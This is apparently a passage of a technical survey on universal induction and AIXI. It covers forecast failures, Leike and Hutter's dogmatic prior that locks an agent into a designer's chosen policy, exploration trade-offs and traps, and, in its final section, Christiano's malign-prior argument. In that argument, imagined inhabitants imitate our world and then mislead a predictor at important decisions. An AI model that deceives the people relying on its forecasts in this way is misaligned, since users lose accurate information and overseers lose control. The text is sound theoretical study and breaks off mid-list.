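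Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply these results to an agent that treats its own actions and percepts as a single sequence. They consider an environment that returns the last action as the next percept. For some sequence of actions, the total probability that the unnormalised joint mixture gives to these percepts falls to zero, so its log loss grows without limit. A mixture over environments that take the actions as given has bounded loss on the same sequence. A designer who knows which bits are context can therefore keep the usual regret bound by treating them as context, as the predictor at the pump did with the river.

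Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised joint mixture's probability for the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment of the class, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. They don't know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce the damaging actions in the unnormalised case.

The stochastic case remains open. Suppose each even bit copies its predecessor with probability 0.9 and an opponent chooses the odd bits. Nobody has shown that the normalised predictor's forecasts converge to 0.9, and Wyeth and Hutter consider convergence unlikely. The known guarantees for a joint predictor therefore don't cover environments that resemble a noisy favoured hypothesis inside adversarial data.

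### Random sequences on which the forecasts fail

Some of the exceptional sequences that Solomonoff's theorem allows are harmless. If a fair coin landed heads forever, a predictor could reasonably come to expect heads. More surprisingly, the forecasts can also fail on sequences that look perfectly random.

A sequence is Martin-Löf random for an environment $\mu$ if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out. Equivalently, there is a constant $C$ such that $\xi(x)\le C\,\mu(x)$ for every beginning $x$ of the sequence. The log-probability that $\xi$ assigns to $x$ is therefore at most $\log_2 C$ bits above the one $\mu$ assigns, and by the regret bound it is at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ bits below.

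Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, report that a standard textbook contained a mistaken proof that universal forecasts converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. In their counterexample for the fair coin, bit $n$ is 0 if the universal predictor $\xi$ gives the resulting string a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and 1 otherwise. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, checks by induction that $\xi$ never gives the first $n$ bits a probability above $2^{-n}$, so the sequence is Martin-Löf random. Hutter and Muchnik then show that either $\xi$ or an equal blend of $\xi$ with one specially built component misses the correct forecast by a fixed amount, at a share of the steps that doesn't shrink to zero.

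This left open whether some better-chosen universal predictor would always converge, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) listed the question as unsolved. *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proved that none does, because every universal mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence for the fair coin. Saarinen extends both arguments from the fair coin to any computable environment in which the probability of each outcome always stays above some fixed positive number.

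Forecasts can stay wrong forever while regret stays bounded, because gains on some steps can cancel losses on others. In a simplified example, a predictor gives probability 2/3 to the bit that appears on every odd step and 3/8 to the bit that appears on every even step. The two probabilities multiply to 1/4, the same as for a fair coin, so the predictor's regret relative to the coin returns to zero after every pair of steps.

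A gambler who reinvests everything according to the fair coin's probabilities makes no lasting profit against these forecasts. But a customer who buys one underpriced ticket per step gains 7/24 of a unit every two steps, so her total profit grows without limit. She pays 1/3 for a losing ticket on each odd step and 3/8 for a ticket that pays 1 on each even step. So on exceptional sequences, bounded regret and capped stakes together don't guarantee a bounded loss.

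Through the same kind of cancellation, two universal predictors can disagree forever on some sequence even though their total losses never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. Such sequences have probability zero in every computable environment.

Some predictors that are not universal in the wider class avoid these failures. Hutter and Muchnik prove that a mixture over only the computable environments converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence of every computable environment. Their bound on its total error is finite but grows doubly exponentially with the complexity of the environment.

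No ordinary computer could produce a sequence on which a universal predictor fails to converge, and nobody should expect to get one by tossing a coin. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that every universal predictor converges on all 2-random sequences, which pass even the randomness tests that require a halting oracle. A tester with such an oracle could therefore distinguish the sequences that defeat a predictor from ordinary coin tosses, and an opponent would need the same oracle to generate the sequence that Hutter and Muchnik construct.

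## Why acting agents can be exploited without limit

An opponent needs a halting oracle to make a universal predictor lose at least a bit at every step forever, but she can exploit a universal agent with only a suitable prior and a world that gives the agent a small, steady reward. The agent can then miss almost all the available reward for as long as it runs, while the same prior makes a passive predictor lose only a few bits.

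### Heaven and Hell

After Leike and Hutter published this result in 2015, participants in an online discussion worked out a version with two worlds, in which an agent prints 0 or 1 at each step. In both worlds, a 0 earns a small reward $\varepsilon$. A 1 earns the full reward of 1 in Heaven, but in Hell a single 1 ends all reward forever. Suppose the prior makes Hell more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as probable as Heaven. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, Heaven has a probability below 1/101, so switching to 1s gives an expected reward below 1/101 per step, while continuing with 0s gives 0.01 for certain. The agent therefore prints a 0. Because a 0 earns the same reward in both worlds, Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged, and the agent faces the same choice at every later step.

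One participant objected that a real world is unlikely to give a reward of exactly $\varepsilon$ for each 0. As soon as it gives any other reward, the data refute both Hell and Heaven, and they no longer constrain the agent. The same participant offered a better example, in which Hell makes the same predictions as an ordinary universal prior as long as the agent keeps printing "I am stupid", but gives no reward ever again once the agent prints anything else. While the agent keeps printing the sentence, nothing it observes can count against this Hell.

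### The dogmatic prior step by step

Leike and Hutter prove the general result with the same construction. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any small $\varepsilon$. The favoured environment $\nu$ gives percepts the same probabilities as $\xi$ as long as every action so far agrees with $\pi$. From the first action that differs, $\nu$ returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 at every step. A program can approximate $\nu$ from below, because it can do so for $\xi$ and can calculate $\pi$. So $\nu$ belongs to the class, and by the mixing lemma

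$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

is again a universal mixture. (Its weights sum to less than 1, which the definition allows.) Leike and Hutter call the prior behind $\xi'$ dogmatic.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout a history $h$. Then $\nu(h)=\xi(h)$, and the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$w(\nu\mid h)=\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

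For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 99.01 per cent at the start and 99.01 per cent after a million steps, whatever the agent has observed.

The agent now has to choose its next action. If it continues with $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so the expected value is $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, the value that $\pi$ would have under the original mixture. If the agent does anything else, $\nu$ contributes nothing, and $\xi$ contributes at most the maximum value of 1, multiplied by its share:

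$$V_{\xi'}(\text{deviate})\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\ <\ \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the limit is 0.0099. So whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h)>\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ recommends is the only optimal one, which completes the proof.

The agent's forecasts give no sign of a problem. Along $\pi$ they are identical to the forecasts of $\xi$, so they converge to the truth just as quickly. The agent also learns the value of its own policy. If it follows $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, then

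$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}\ \to\ 0$$

with $\mu$-probability 1, a result that Leike and Hutter call on-policy convergence.

### What the same change costs a predictor

A designer can build such a prior into a universal machine like the earlier ten-bit one, but with seven bits instead of ten. The old mixture keeps 1/128 of the weight, so deviating from $\pi$ is again worth less than 0.01. The compiler back to the old machine is only 7 bits long. For other values of $\varepsilon$, its length is $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up.

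A forecaster who uses $\xi'$ loses at most $\log_2(2/\varepsilon)$ bits more than one who uses $\xi$, or about 7.6 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Suppose she watches a stranger press buttons. The first time the stranger departs from $\pi$ and is still rewarded, the data refute $\nu$, and from then on she makes the same forecasts as someone who uses $\xi$. An agent with the same prior never departs from $\pi$, so it never sees the data that would refute $\nu$.

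| $\varepsilon$ | Compiler length (bits) | Most a forecaster loses extra (bits) | Share of the available reward that the agent can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4.3 | almost 90% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 7.6 | almost 99% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 11.0 | almost 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 20.9 | almost 99.9999% |

The true environment doesn't have to be very improbable for this to happen. If it has half the weight in $\xi$, it still has about 0.5 per cent of the weight after the change. A forecaster in that environment loses less than 9 bits in total, while an agent can miss almost all the available reward.

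### How little reward holds the agent

Suppose pressing a left button gives a reward of 0.02, pressing a right button gives 1, and $\pi$ is "always press left". As the agent learns the left button's reward, its expected value approaches 0.02, which is above 0.01, so it keeps pressing left. After a million steps it has collected 20,000 units and missed 980,000, and the shortfall grows by 0.98 with each further step. With discounting, the loss in value is 0.98, almost the largest possible. The agent's surprise stays small throughout. If this world has a complexity of 30 bits, the total regret of the agent's forecasts is at most 31 bits.

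The argument requires the agent's expected value to stay above $\varepsilon$ from the start, even before the agent has learnt what reward the left button gives. Under $\xi$ the expected value of $\pi$ is positive after every history, and here it settles at 0.02, so its minimum is above zero. If that minimum is below 0.01, choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ satisfies the requirement.

To free the agent without changing its prior, someone would have to withhold all reward until its expected value fell so low that it had little to lose by trying something else. A single deviation that didn't lead to permanent zero reward would then refute $\nu$. A participant in the online discussion pointed out that this may be impossible in practice if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, because an occasional accidental reward could keep the expected value above the threshold.

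Since $\pi$ can be any computable policy, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can be made to imitate any of them. For every such policy and every margin, some universal prior keeps AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's in all environments, including uncomputable ones. To prove this, they choose a number of steps after which discounting makes later rewards negligible. There are only finitely many histories up to that point, so one value of $\varepsilon$ is small enough for all of them. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the imitation can be exact, and the policy can even be uncomputable, since a finite table can store all its actions.

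For finite lifetimes, Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which all policies are equally good. The machine that defines this prior reads one random bit per step to decide whether to reverse the agent's action before passing it on, so the agent's actions have no effect on the distribution of its percepts. This machine needs a compiler of $m$ bits for a lifetime of $m$ steps, whereas the dogmatic machine in the example needs only 7 bits for any lifetime, as long as the expected value of $\pi$ stays above 0.01.

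Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to several standard problems. In a bandit problem, where each lever gives rewards from its own fixed distribution, AIXI can get stuck on any lever with a positive expected reward. In a world of states and transitions, it can get stuck in any loop that gives some reward. Another task rewards AIXI for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ predicts every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong, its average reward is 1/3 per step, which is far above $\varepsilon$. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ therefore predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

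This last example stops working if the agent considers only the next reward. On two steps out of three, $\pi$ earns nothing, so an agent that has learnt this loses nothing at that step by guessing differently. An agent with a longer horizon would risk the future reward from every third step. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's earlier result that AIXI with a one-step horizon succeeds at sequence prediction. However, this agent may learn very slowly. It guesses wrong only when it considers the wrong guess at least as probable as the right one, so each mistake removes at least $w(\mu)$ from the total weight of the mixture. This limits the number of mistakes to $1/w(\mu)$, or about a million for a weight of $2^{-20}$, whereas a passive predictor makes at most 20.

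In $\nu$, the zero rewards begin on the same step that the agent deviates from $\pi$. So if $\pi$ gives a small reward at every step, as the left button does, even an agent that looks only one step ahead will stay with $\pi$.

Leike and Hutter mention a more general exception. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. It is ergodic, roughly, if the agent can always return to any state, so that no mistake is permanent. If the mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and the agent plans further and further ahead, its value converges to the best possible value. The restriction applies to the agent's hypotheses as well as to the true world. For example, the two buttons are harmless, but an agent whose mixture includes $\nu$ still gets stuck on the left one.

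### Is obedience a mistake?

Several people in the online discussion thought the agent was behaving sensibly. If any deviation has a 99 per cent chance of ending all reward forever, it is reasonable to settle for a small but certain reward. The theorem supports this view, since it proves that $\pi$ is optimal under $\xi'$. Others replied that Hell has a high probability only because someone chose a strange programming language, and that no observation ever supported it.

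The objection justifies the agent's choice of action but not the designer's choice of prior. People also avoid some experiments they believe would be disastrous. One participant compared the agent to a person who never tries suicide, which is wise, and to a person who never breaks a frightening taboo, which may not be. Both reason the same way, and whether they are right depends on whether the danger is real.

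AIXI is Pareto optimal under every universal prior, but this gives little reassurance, because Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a rival does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. One can then define an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses as $\pi$ does and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it isn't at least as good in every environment.

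### Every universal agent stops exploring somewhere

The dogmatic prior was constructed deliberately, but Laurent Orseau had already proved in 2010 that AIXI explores too little to be asymptotically optimal under any universal prior. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment of the class. *AIXIjs* (2017) states Orseau's result for any class that includes all computable environments and for any positive prior. There is then an environment in which the Bayes-optimal policy's value stays exactly 1/2 below the best possible value from some step onwards, with probability 1.

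Such a gap can arise with just two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and the right one gives 0. The agent forgoes 1/2 each time it pulls the right lever, and as the failures accumulate, it expects to learn less from each further attempt. Suppose it tries the right lever for the last time at step 100. A second world is identical except that the right lever gives 1 from step 101 onwards. The agent receives the same percepts there, so it behaves in the same way and gets 1/2 per step forever when it could have got 1.

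An opponent can build this second world without an oracle. She can make the right lever improve on any date after the agent's last attempt, and she doesn't have to know exactly when that attempt was. The agent never observes the improvement, so its forecasts remain accurate. Leike concludes that no positive prior leads to enough exploration for asymptotic optimality, and that the prior's bias persists indefinitely.

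### Experiments in small mazes

In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested approximations of these agents in grid mazes, most of them 10 by 10 tiles (*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). The agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions or stay where it is. It sees only which adjacent tiles are walls. One tile contains a dispenser that gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It can recognise the dispenser only by standing on it and receiving a reward.

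The agents estimated the value of their actions from 600 random simulations of the next six steps. Each reward counted 0.99 times as much as one a step earlier, so six steps covered only about 6 per cent of the discounted future. Covering 99 per cent would require planning 459 steps ahead. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs for each type of agent.

The Bayesian agent used one of two sets of hypotheses. In the first, it knew the maze and was uncertain only about the dispenser's position. In the second, it was uncertain about what each tile contained. Both versions more or less stopped exploring after about 150 steps, but the agent with the broader uncertainty explored more and earned significantly more reward. In a 20 by 20 maze, however, even this agent settled for a poor dispenser and never found the better one, despite exploring much of the maze.

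In another comparison, a preference for certain hypotheses helped the agent. Aslanides and colleagues made the dispenser give a reward every time and tested an agent that always acts on the simplest hypothesis the data haven't refuted. They ranked the hypotheses by the dispenser's position, row by row from the top, so the "simple" ones tended to place it near the agent's starting point. This agent did much better than the Bayesian agent with equal prior weights, which often went deep into the maze before checking the nearby tiles. Their explanation suggests that the advantage would shrink or disappear if the dispenser were far from the starting point.

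These experiments support the claim that Bayesian agents stop exploring early, but they don't test the theorem about dogmatic priors, because all the Bayesian agents started with equal weights and no hypothesis included a Hell. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the agents planned only six steps ahead. The related thesis, *AIXIjs*, demonstrates a dogmatic prior preventing a Bayesian agent from exploring.

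### Adding exploration

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp is designed to explore more than AIXI. It normally acts like AIXI, but before each decision it also calculates the expected information gain from exploring, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which environment is the true one, measured as entropy. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold, the agent spends a period only gathering information. The period is long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and the threshold falls towards zero over time.

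This is enough to overcome a dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a single deviation from $\pi$ would settle whether $\nu$ is true, and the expected gain from settling it is about 0.08 bits. The weight of $\nu$ never changes while the agent follows $\pi$, so this gain stays available until the threshold falls below it. The agent then deviates. More generally, Leike and Hutter report that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that

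$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big(V^*_\mu-V^{\pi}_\mu\big)\ \to\ 0$$

with probability 1 in every environment of the class, whichever universal machine the designer chose. (The two values at step $k$ are those given the history so far.)

Information gain is a better guide to exploration than surprise. An agent that looks for improbable percepts can watch a source of random noise forever, although it has nothing left to learn there. But information alone isn't a sensible goal either. In one of the maze experiments, a purely information-seeking agent soon found the dispenser, ignored it and explored more than 90 per cent of the maze within 440 steps. BayesExp combines information-seeking with the pursuit of reward.

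The weakness of BayesExp is that, according to Leike and Hutter, it has to take exploratory actions even when it calculates that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the dogmatic example, it deviates from $\pi$ even though it estimates a 99 per cent chance that this will end all reward forever.

Thompson sampling is another way to add exploration. The agent picks one environment at random according to the posterior weights, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior, it picks $\nu$ at least 99 per cent of the time and follows $\pi$. Otherwise, it may pick an environment where a different policy is optimal. If it picks $\nu$ exactly 99 per cent of the time and every other pick leads to a deviation, the chance that it is still following $\pi$ is about 37 per cent after 100 picks and 0.7 per cent after 500.

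*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. It leaves open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly asymptotically optimal, although Aslanides and colleagues list it as such. The agent explores only by following policies that are optimal in an environment it has picked, so it may never learn what other actions would do.

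In the mazes, Thompson sampling usually did worse than the ordinary Bayesian agent, despite its stronger guarantee. The Thompson sampling agent searched slowly because it had to pick a possible position for the dispenser, walk there and wait. It couldn't plan a route to a position more than six steps away. The difference shrank when Aslanides and colleagues let both agents plan ten steps ahead and gave them 100 milliseconds for each action, because Thompson sampling needs less computation per simulation.

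Leike and Hutter also mention optimism, which Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied in 2012. An optimistic agent acts as if the most rewarding environment it still considers plausible were the true one. With the dogmatic prior, it will deviate from $\pi$ as long as it considers environments other than $\nu$ plausible. But for any action, even jumping into a ravine, a universal mixture contains an environment that gives the full reward for it. The designer must therefore choose a probability below which the agent ignores an environment. The agent stays with $\pi$ if this threshold is too high and will try almost anything if it is too low.

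### The problem of traps

Falling into a trap can make an agent asymptotically optimal. Once it can't escape, all actions are equally bad, so any action it takes is the best available. *AIXIjs* and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* both give this as a reason not to take asymptotic optimality too seriously. The guarantee compares the agent only with what it could still achieve from its present situation, not with what it could have achieved by acting differently earlier.

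*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. For every action, the class contains environments in which that action becomes worthwhile at some late time. The agent therefore can't stop testing actions, including the ones that would destroy it.

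AIXI avoids this fate because it isn't asymptotically optimal. Depending on its prior and what it has seen, it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. The traveller in the first example would have survived if her prior had made her suspicious of bridges, but the same prior would have kept her from ever crossing a safe one. No rule about how much to explore can be right in both worlds if they look the same until she steps onto the bridge.

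### A forced learning phase

One participant in the online discussion proposed a learning phase, in which an operator explores on the agent's behalf by overriding its controls and making it try many different actions. This works well against the dogmatic prior as Leike and Hutter define it, because the first forced deviation that doesn't lead to permanent zero reward refutes $\nu$. The agent then acts as it would have under the original mixture $\xi$.

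A critic asked how the operator could know when the agent had explored enough. Suppose the prior gives large weight to an environment that is just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun. The operator can't test this hypothesis during the learning phase, and the agent might try to test it afterwards.

A small change to the dogmatic prior also defeats any learning phase whose length the prior's designer knows in advance. Let $\nu$ copy $\xi$ whatever the agent does until the phase ends at step $T$, and punish deviations from $\pi$ only after that. The operator's experiments then leave the weight of $\nu$ at 99.01 per cent, and the earlier proof applies from step $T$ onwards. The compiler that recovers the old machine still needs only 7 bits. Such a prior seems unlikely to arise without a malicious designer, but the example shows that no amount of passive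 or forced experience is enough for every universal prior.

The proposal's author accepted that an absurd prior would require an absurdly long learning phase, and therefore restricted the claim to a loosely defined set of good universal priors. The author also argued for a learning phase even with a good prior, because a real system can't immediately work out all the consequences of its prior, so its early behaviour will differ from what the designer specified. On this view, a system should rely on guarantees that don't depend on a prior during its early growth, and on Bayesian planning only later.

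### A better prior

The critic wanted to improve the prior instead. A Bayesian agent already weighs the information it could gain from an action against the risk, so with a sensible prior it would explore a sensible amount without being forced to. To the hope that some minimum rate of exploration might work for all ordinary priors, the critic replied with an example from physics. Two theories fit all the evidence so far, and an experiment could distinguish them, but if one of them is true, the experiment would destroy the universe. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable that theory is, and a fixed rate of exploration doesn't vary with that probability.

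It would be hard to find fault with this argument if anyone knew how to specify the right prior.

 

Universality alone doesn't protect an acting agent from exploitation, since the dogmatic prior is universal. Leike and Hutter call the machine that defines this prior unnatural. Some participants in the discussion expected that an ordinary programming language with nothing strange added would avoid the problem, but they had no proof.

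Requiring short compilers doesn't clearly exclude the dogmatic machine either. The compiler from the dogmatic machine back to the reference machine is 7 bits long for $\varepsilon=0.01$. For the compiler in the other direction, Leike and Hutter give a length equal to the sum of the complexities of the reference machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, plus a constant. If $\pi$ is as simple as "always press left", this compiler is short too. A limit on compiler length would have to be very strict to exclude such a machine, and might then also exclude many useful priors.

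Orseau's result also applies to the best prior anyone could find, so in some environments the agent would still stop exploring too early. Supporters of a better prior can accept this, because an agent that eventually tried everything would try some things that are fatal. They want an agent that does well in the worlds that deserve to be taken seriously, and the prior has to determine which worlds those are.

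### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI assumes that it acts on its environment from outside. Wyeth and Hutter call it a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Recent work studies embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with their percepts. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, embedding could make dogmatic beliefs worse, because an embedded agent can treat its own action as evidence about which world it lives in. It may therefore take a departure from its usual policy as strong evidence that it lives in a world with little reward, even if the action itself does no harm.

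The same work extends the problem to groups. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. In any environment with several agents, any deterministic policies, however bad, form a subjective equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For example, two traders could refuse to deal with each other forever because each believes that a deal would lead to ruin. The result holds for both embedded and traditional agents.

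The result depends on the agents being uncertain about their rewards. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if the players in a repeated game know their payoffs and see each other's moves, traditional agents in any subjective equilibrium behave as they would in some Nash equilibrium, where each player's policy is a best response to what the others actually do. Dogmatic fear of a Hell requires an agent that doesn't know what reward an untried action would bring, and a universal agent starts out without that knowledge.

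*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents, but notes that active exploration can incapacitate them. It describes safely exploring enough to correct dogmatic beliefs as a critical open challenge.

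## Hypotheses that contain an imitator of the favoured world

The dogmatic prior traps an agent because a designer added a Hell to it. In 2016, the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that an ordinary universal prior may already contain hypotheses in which intelligent beings deliberately mislead its users. These hypotheses describe simple universes whose inhabitants work out what we will observe, reproduce it bit by bit, and then output something false when an important decision depends on the forecast. A prior that gives such beings control over important forecasts is called malign. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets out the argument, with objections and replies.

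In the bridge and pump examples, the look-alike was real and the predictor favoured something else. Here our own world $\nu$ is real, and we want the predictor to favour it. The look-alike $\mu$ is only a hypothesis in the mixture, but it might have more weight than $\nu$, because a copy can have a shorter description than the original.

### Simple universes with inhabitants

Suppose we point a camera at a street and use a universal predictor to predict the next bits it records. The obvious program simulates our universe from the beginning and outputs what the camera records. The laws of physics may have a short description, but the program also has to specify the planet, the device, the starting time and how the device turns light into bits.

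Another program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have simulated ours. Xu uses an imaginary programming language to show that an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one. The language deletes every letter of a program unless it appears ten times in a row, but leaves text in quotation marks alone. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. So the shortest way to write almost anything in the new language is to spell exec with each letter repeated ten times and put an ordinary Python program in quotes after it.

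Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Programs for it can take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 6 bytes for the rule, 8 for an 8-by-8 starting pattern, and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

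The figure for the starting pattern is the most doubtful. Xu points out that ten cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and that in a related game twelve are enough for one that copies itself, but neither pattern is close to intelligent life. However, the prior does not penalize running time, so the program can run for as long as evolution takes.

Xu compares these 10 to 1,000 bytes with the observations behind an important decision, which would contain at least a million bytes of information. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because if short laws and an address generate the same observations, the direct program doesn't need a million bytes either.

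Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then goes wrong need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. It would be longer if a programmer had to write the switch into it. In Xu's argument, though, the inhabitants decide to deviate because it serves their aims, and the same short program generates that decision along with everything else in their universe.

### Reasons to influence the prior

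Inhabitants who discover that their universe has simple laws can infer that universal priors give it appreciable weight. If someone in another universe uses such a prior to make decisions, the inhabitants' actions affect that person's forecasts. The inhabitants could use this influence to gain resources in the other universe, for instance by getting somebody to write and run a program that serves their aims.

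If only one civilisation in a thousand would try this, the argument needs just 10 more bits. The civilisations that do try may have opposing aims, so their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls exponentially with complexity, so the simplest universe may dominate the rest. If it doesn't, a hundred equally weighted civilisations could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, so that any one that acts usually has little competition.

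It is less clear whether the inhabitants' actions could affect us. Nobody can run all the programs in a universal mixture, so at best a user reasons about what those programs would print. Christiano accepts that the argument fails if no civilisation sees this as a reason to act. If a few do, the hypothesis takes some more bits to specify. A critic had objected that inhabitants who thought they were being simulated would never dare to deviate, since a wrong forecast would end the simulation. But on Christiano's account the user only imagines the inhabitants, so there is no simulation to end.

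In the discussion of Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one commenter suggested that an agent using a universal predictor could remove the motive for imitation by adopting a policy of ignoring imitators. Nobody would then gain by imitating its world, so it could regard imitation as improbable. Another commenter replied that the agent first needs a model of its situation, which comes from the prior, and that the imitators' influence is, to the agent, just a belief about what will happen next. Nobody in the discussion had a formal version of the policy, and it wouldn't help a passive predictor, which has no policy to choose.

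If everyone distrusted the prior, there would also be no motive to manipulate it, because there would be no users to influence. Xu notes that the motive remains if some civilisation has so much computing power that it starts relying on a close approximation of the prior before it notices the danger.

### Finding the output and the data

The inhabitants have to control the part of their universe that the program reads. Xu gives the example of a program in the prior that simulates our universe and, from 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron. This program is long and has very little weight, but inhabitants of the Game of Life could look for shorter ones, such as a program that reads a cell near the starting pattern.

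A critic of Christiano's argument objected that the inhabitants of a universe can't observe which cell the program reads, or whether a living cell counts as a 1 or a 0. A Turing machine can write its output on a separate tape that it never reads, so the output has no effect on the world it simulates. The critic considered a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. In each of 80 situations, it could print a 0, a 1 or nothing, which makes $3^{80}$ possible rules. Choosing one takes about 127 bits, and intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants guess which rule is used, because they have no evidence to reason from.

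Christiano replied that wrong guesses don't harm the inhabitants' plan. Suppose they encode 1s and 0s as two kinds of high-energy photon. If the program reads the photons the other way round, it prints our data with every bit reversed, and the predictor eliminates it at once. The inhabitants can also send the data through many channels, so the plan depends only on the combined weight of the rules that read any of those channels correctly. Very few rules read a particular camera on Earth either, since its builders knew nothing about the machine. Comparing these two sets of rules is the right approach, but neither side has counted them.

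Timing causes a similar difficulty. A program that reads a cell from the first step prints a long useless sequence before anyone evolves who can control that cell. Xu replies that the direct program must also start reading at some late time, and that a few bits can specify a very large number. Wyeth still lists timing as an obstacle and credits Abram Demski with the point that the address of a very late event may be too complex.

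The inhabitants also have to know what to print. Christiano imagines that they spend billions of years simulating other civilisations to learn which universal machines those civilisations use to define complexity and which data they give their predictors. The inhabitants can choose at random from a list of data streams worth influencing, but we then have to account for the probability that they choose ours. They also can't calculate the universal mixture, because that is impossible in any computable universe. Wyeth points out that this could make it hard for several groups of imitators to reason about each other.

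A user could make the imitators' task harder by choosing the machine based on obscure historical facts. Xu suggests this defence but notes that it fails if some civilisation can simulate our history precisely. It may also fail if the imitators can coordinate across universes.

### Counting the bits on both sides

Each total below is the combined weight of all hypotheses of one kind. The numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison, except where the text names a source.

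| Part of the description | Reading our data directly | Reading an imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 110 | 110 |
| Address of the camera | 200 | – |
| A channel that the inhabitants control | – | 60 |
| Inhabitants who try this (1 in 1,000) | – | 10 |
| Choosing our data from a list of $10^{15}$ streams | – | 50 |
| Total (bits) | 310 | 230 |

If both universes are about equally simple, the lengths of their laws cancel. The comparison then depends on how long it takes to specify the camera's address for the direct hypothesis, and the channel, the motive and the choice of target for the imitators. In this example, the imitators have $2^{80}$ times as much weight as the direct hypothesis.

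The imitators' main advantage is that they have fewer candidates to choose from. The direct hypothesis has to pick the camera out of everything in the universe, while the imitators consider only data that somebody is using for important decisions. This saving is often called the anthropic update. Christiano illustrates it by supposing that only one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, which saves 50 bits. Xu estimates that a civilisation would care about one universe in a million to one in a billion, because only those use a machine that gives the civilisation a large weight. That saves 20 to 30 bits, and considering only the one decision in a thousand that is important saves another 10.

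An imitation does no harm until the imitators deviate, and those who never deviate forecast as well as the direct hypothesis. Let $d$ be the share of the imitators' weight that deviates now and towards the same false outcome. Let $A$ be the total for the direct hypothesis in bits and $B$ the total for the imitators. While all of them fit the data, the predictor gives the false outcome a probability of

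$$\frac{d}{1+2^{\,B-A}} .$$

With the totals in the table, this is almost exactly $d$. The predictor gives the false outcome a probability of 90 per cent if nine tenths of the imitators deviate together, but only 0.1 per cent if one in a thousand does. In the second case, the honest imitators protect the user. The result is also very sensitive to the number of bits the channel takes. If it takes 150 bits instead of 60, the imitators' total rises to 320, and the probability stays below 0.1 per cent even if all of them deviate.

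The critic also proposed a competitor that needs no inhabitants. A program could describe the universal prior itself, restricted to data that matter to decision-makers, and sample from that. It would get the benefit of the short list without any tendency to deviate. The critic's best guess was about 30 bits for this program and 96 for the imitators, made up as follows:

- 18 bits for intelligent inhabitants to evolve
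- 18 bits for the output not to have started before then
- 40 bits for a good guess about the channel
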